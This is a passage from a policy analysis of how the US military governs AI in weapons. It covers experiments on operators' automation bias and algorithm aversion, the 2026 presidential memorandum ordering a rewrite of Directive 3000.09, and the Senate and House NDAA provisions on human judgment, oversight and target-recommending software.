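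In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn expected that people who knew a little about AI would rely on it most. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index of AI background and estimated how often people changed their answer after AI advice. The rate was 20 percent for those with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Skill also made a difference, as people who had failed every practice round changed their answer more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score.

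Learning that the AI had undergone extensive testing made a substantial difference only to people whose general trust in AI was above the median. If operators respond the same way, test results may do little to build justified confidence among those who distrust AI most.

The curve is limited as evidence of bias. It measures how often people switched, and switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. The researchers could not assign AI background at random, so people with more of it may have differed in other ways. Only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so there is little data at the top of the scale. The participants were also civilians doing one short task with no lives at stake.

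Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. The estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians when the analysis included only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

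The cadets also paid more attention to how much the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The civilians' figures were almost equal. The cadets' behavior is close to what the department means by justified confidence, although the study cannot show that West Point's training produced it. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and scored 52 percent during practice, compared with the cadets' 77 percent.

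The study's result on under-trust is less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But their total of 516 cadet trials is about the number of easy rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. That total therefore seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. They also acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

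Better evidence of under-trust comes from a study whose summary appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting aid and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Despite widespread fears of automation bias, they found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

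This gives some support to the directive's requirement that the relevant personnel be able to explain the technology, though the directive does not cover decision-support systems like the one in the study. It is less clear that the participants were wrong to hesitate. The law of war requires care when civilians are at risk, and an experiment cannot reproduce the pressure of a real campaign. The Cove recounts press reports that Israeli personnel in Gaza approved targets from an AI system called Lavender after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military disputes the reporting, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the early accounts of such quick approvals are probably wrong.

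Improving an AI system may also make over-trust worse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

### What each side would change

Those who worry about over-trust want changes in training and design. Hawley wants crews to learn from "tough cases" beyond routine drills, and to build trust through experience of when the system fails. He also wants skilled users to try out prototypes early, because the department usually leaves serious evaluation until it is too late to change much. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants certification before the department awards a contract. Kahn and colleagues' 2024 brief recommends qualification standards for users, consistent interfaces and regular reviews of procedure as the technology changes.

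The proposals in The Cove are for individual units. Before authorizing a strike, a commander would repeat aloud the AI's recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the source of its data. Riskier strikes would need a second approver, and reviews afterwards would record what people had done to verify the target. The records would be useful, but the spoken check could itself become a rote drill, like those Army investigators criticized in Patriot training.

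People who worry about too little trust would put systems into use sooner and let experience build confidence, which fits the current administration's case for speed. Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, gives the decisive role to the people who use the systems. The cadets' results are somewhat encouraging, since the cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and followed its bad advice less often.

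Experience can also lead people to trust a machine too much. In Horowitz and Kahn's results, people with some AI background relied on AI more than people with almost none, and Patriot's success in 1991 made the Army less careful. Experience corrects an operator's trust only if the operator finds out when the machine was wrong. In the example of 100 choices, the operator who accepts every answer learns nothing from the program's ten errors unless somebody points them out.

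Trainers could do this by mixing right and wrong recommendations into exercises, as the experiments did, and counting how often crews accept the wrong ones and overrule the right ones. The directive allows such exercises but does not require them.

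## The 2026 order to rewrite the directive and the attempt to define its standard

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with an "any lawful use" rule, under which companies that sell AI to the department cannot forbid a use that the law permits. The strategy did not amend Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 text still required AI in weapons to follow the five ethical principles and the 2022 strategy. In theory the department can follow those principles while rejecting a vendor's restrictions, because it sets the principles for itself. But the rule removes an outside check, so only the law and the department's own policy limit how it uses a commercial model.

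The department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, clashed over this in February and were still in court in September. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable, and mass surveillance of Americans. As Klare recounted in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), Hegseth answered that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI and declared the company a "supply chain risk", which largely barred it from federal contracts.

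### The presidential memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the department to rewrite the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update. The two earlier versions were ten years apart, but after this update the department must review the directive every year to keep up with changes in AI.

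The memorandum treats slow adoption as the main problem. It blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". National security staff are to get the most advanced commercial models "without delay". Agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so that the government would no longer lag behind the public. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents faster adoption as a response to "surging demand".

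The memorandum's four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under the assurance pillar, AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them rigorously. Companies must not be able to disable a system that troops depend on, or change it substantially without the government's approval. The memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review and to set up a curriculum on what AI can and cannot do.

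The curriculum could help operators judge when to rely on a system. But the memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An operator who approves every recommendation without looking still has that ability, so a system can meet the definition even if nobody corrects it.

The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions "human oversight" only to complain that America's competitors show little regard for it. The "full confidence" it promises users is confidence that their tools will be available, whereas the 2022 strategy called for operators' confidence to rest on evidence of performance. The accountability pillar makes commanders answerable for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but does not mention the use of force. The memorandum therefore gives the people rewriting the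 directive little guidance on the directive's central standard, and they could keep, define or weaken that standard and still claim to have followed the order.

Commentators disagreed about the direction of the new policy. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, described a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The privacy group EPIC took a similar view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). But Klare saw the memorandum as more cautious than the administration's earlier statements, and pointed to its language on testing.

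Both readings are defensible because they compare the memorandum with different documents. It is looser in tone than National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's equivalent, which it rescinded, but it requires more than Trump's first AI orders of 2025, which were mainly about removing rules.

### Senator Gallego's objections

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze how changes to the directive might endanger American troops. He feared that weaker safeguards and reviews would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths.

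His argument was largely about military power. The United States fights from bases in other countries and flies through their airspace, and a host government might withdraw permission if an autonomous weapon killed its citizens. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such deaths by manipulating a system that the department had fielded too quickly. This objection is stronger than a general appeal for caution because it applies even if speed is the goal, since losing bases would slow operations.

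Gallego asked six questions and requested answers by June 26. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that begin with a recommendation from a decision-support system. He also asked whether allies had been briefed about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff working on civilian harm. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* covered the letter but included no reply from the department.

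### The Senate committee's definition

Also in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put the directive's standard into law by adding rules on autonomous weapons and military AI to its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The text also borrows from Senator Mark Kelly's *S. 4682* (2026), introduced on June 4, which would set requirements for human judgment in the use of force.

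The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It then lists features a system must have. The committee also wanted the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the list sets conditions for using autonomous weapons rather than trying to ban them.

| Senate requirement | What it provides | Effect on over-trust |
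|---|---|---|
| Supervision by human operators | Somebody is responsible for watching the system | Only makes intervention possible |
| Means to intervene or terminate | The operator can stop an attack | Only makes intervention possible |
| Fail-safes that allow manual control | The crew can take over after a failure | Only makes intervention possible |
| Monitoring data for controllers | The operator can see what the system is doing | Could reduce it, if the data reveal likely errors |
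| Records of target selection data and logic | Reviewers can work out why the system chose a target | Could reduce it, if trainers use the records |
| Testing in realistic conditions | The department learns how often the system fails | Could reduce it, if operators learn the results |
| Incident repository | The department can find repeated failures and near misses | Could reduce it, if crews study the cases |

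The first three requirements would have done little to help the Patriot officer who ordered the launchers to ready in 2003, because he was already supervising the system and could have stopped it from firing. Better monitoring data might have helped him, but the draft requires only "adequate" data, and officials would have to interpret that word too.

Records of target selection would be more useful if they also covered the operator. Suppose a program mistakes a fuel truck for a missile launcher because the two have a similar outline, and an officer approves the strike after four seconds. A record of the program's data and logic can explain the mistake. A reviewer would also need to know what the officer looked at, and for how long, to discover that the officer never checked the image.

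The incident repository comes closest to dealing with over-trust, because it would cover near misses as well as failures and unintended behavior. If the officer spots the fuel truck in time, other crews can learn from the case. But people can only report errors they notice, and crews who trust a system too much are the least likely to notice them. The repository would also miss most cases of under-trust, as do the directive's rules on unintended engagements.

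The draft makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that systems work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries", a phrase taken from the directive. The Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon had proposed cutting this office's budget by two-thirds. The office could hardly take on a larger role after such a cut.

The committee's list makes the standard more specific without settling what "appropriate" means. For example, the list provides no way to judge whether a dozen guns are too many for one operator to supervise, even if each has a stop button and a clear display. The draft may be stricter than the directive in one respect. If every system needs a way for people to intervene or terminate an attack, it is hard to see how a missile that finds its own target and has no communications link could qualify, unless its ability to break off by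 itself counts.

Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the draft would also essentially ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as well as the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons or to track people in the United States. The nuclear ban is clear because it specifies a decision that a machine may not make. The ban on lethal force depends on the same undefined phrase as before, so it would turn the standard into law without setting its threshold.

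Another article in Small Wars Journal said that Kelly's amendment would effectively override the president's order by preventing the department from removing people from the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to an attack. This overstates both documents. The memorandum does not order the removal of people, and the directive already lets some weapons select and attack targets by themselves. The amendment would stop the department from abandoning the human judgment standard or the senior review on its own authority. The committee sent the whole bill to the Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it for other reasons, including its cost.

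### The House alternative

In the version a subcommittee published in May, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would instead require the department to rewrite its own policies, including Directive 3000.09. It lists subjects the new policies must address but leaves the rules to the department.

The House text calls for "realistic and combat-effective" requirements on how operators intervene and override a system, and for rules on auditing and accountability. Testing and human training must match the risk of the mission. Operators need training because a stop button is of little use until they have learned when the system is likely to be wrong. The text also calls for procedures to field a system quickly after major changes to its software, models or data. That speed could conflict with the purpose of retesting, which is to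 find out whether the change has made the system less reliable.

The most important difference is that the House text covers AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, even if they do not fire anything. The policies would sort these systems into categories and set suitable requirements for each category.

The House version would also require the department to tell the defence committees, twice a year until the end of 2032, which systems and uses it had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. Members could then see how officials interpret the standard in practice. The public might still learn nothing about the reviews, because the provision does not require the department to publish the reports.

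A separate section would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, much like the Senate's repository. The full House committee kept this program and the policy update in the bill it approved in June, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

The Senate draft would make the standard harder for the department to drop, because officials cannot repeal a law. The House text would cover more of the systems that influence attacks, but the department could satisfy it by rushing out weak rules.

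### Software that recommends targets

The scope of the House text addresses a gap in the directive. The directive requires a senior review for a small drone that searches for one model of tank, but not for a program that searches satellite images of a whole region and sends an officer a ranked list of hundreds of possible targets. The program needs no such review because the officer formally selects each target, even though the program may influence far more attacks than the drone.

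Officers can reject the program's suggestions, and their approval is a safeguard if they examine the evidence. The experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that they always will. Approval also cannot correct the ranking's effect on decisions, since an officer who carefully checks the first fifty targets may never see the one ranked last.

It would be hard to send every such program through the existing process, because developers update software often and the few senior officials who conduct the reviews could not examine each new version. Decision-support systems are also already subject to the 2020 principles, and the law of war applies to any strike that results. A more workable rule would reserve the strictest review for programs that recommend people or buildings to attack, and let lower-ranking officials check a program that only plans fuel deliveries. The House text allows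 for different levels of review.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the definitions need an update. More precise definitions would help only in part, because they would still not cover software that is not a weapon.

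The military's targeting doctrine may also be changing. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state news agency, relayed Western press reports about an internal Pentagon document. The revised doctrine reportedly states that people initiate actions under current rules, but that the military may move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. It reportedly adds that the military might need fully autonomous systems because of the speed of future wars and rivals' progress. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision followed years of study. Sputnik is a poor source on American doctrine, so these details may be unreliable.

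If the account is right, the change could matter more than any new definition. A distracted or uncertain operator who does nothing prevents an attack that a person has to start, but allows one that the machine starts and a person can only veto. "Under human control" could mean either that a person must approve an attack or that a person can veto it, and the reported wording does not specify which.

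Sputnik also repeated earlier reports that American planners had used the Maven Smart System, with a Claude model, to choose targets in Iran. If those reports are true, the military was using Anthropic's AI for targeting while arguing with the company over autonomous weapons.

### The position in December 2026

The department does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the president's deadline. It may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it. The 2023 text therefore remains the latest public statement of the policy.

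Congress does not appear to have passed a final defence authorization act either. The House approved its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, almost entirely along party lines, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own bill. Senators voted 50 to 46 in favour, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), but the motion needed 60 votes.

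In September, the watchdog group POGO (2026) expected House and Senate negotiators to start work on a joint text, with the Senate possibly relying on its committee's draft. Lobbying continued in October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent both committees its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The negotiators could combine the Senate's standards with the House's wider scope, or drop either one.

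The department has meanwhile kept expanding its use of unmanned weapons. On September 30 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials intend to nominate its commander by January 7, 2027, and to have it partly operating by October 1. Congress must authorize any new combatant command, and the Senate committee's bill would create a similar one. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

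The mission statement Vincent quoted is about building unmanned systems quickly, cheaply and in large numbers. But according to the Arms Control Association, the Senate's version of the command would also be responsible for joint training and doctrine. A single command could therefore end differences like the one between Patriot and Aegis crews.
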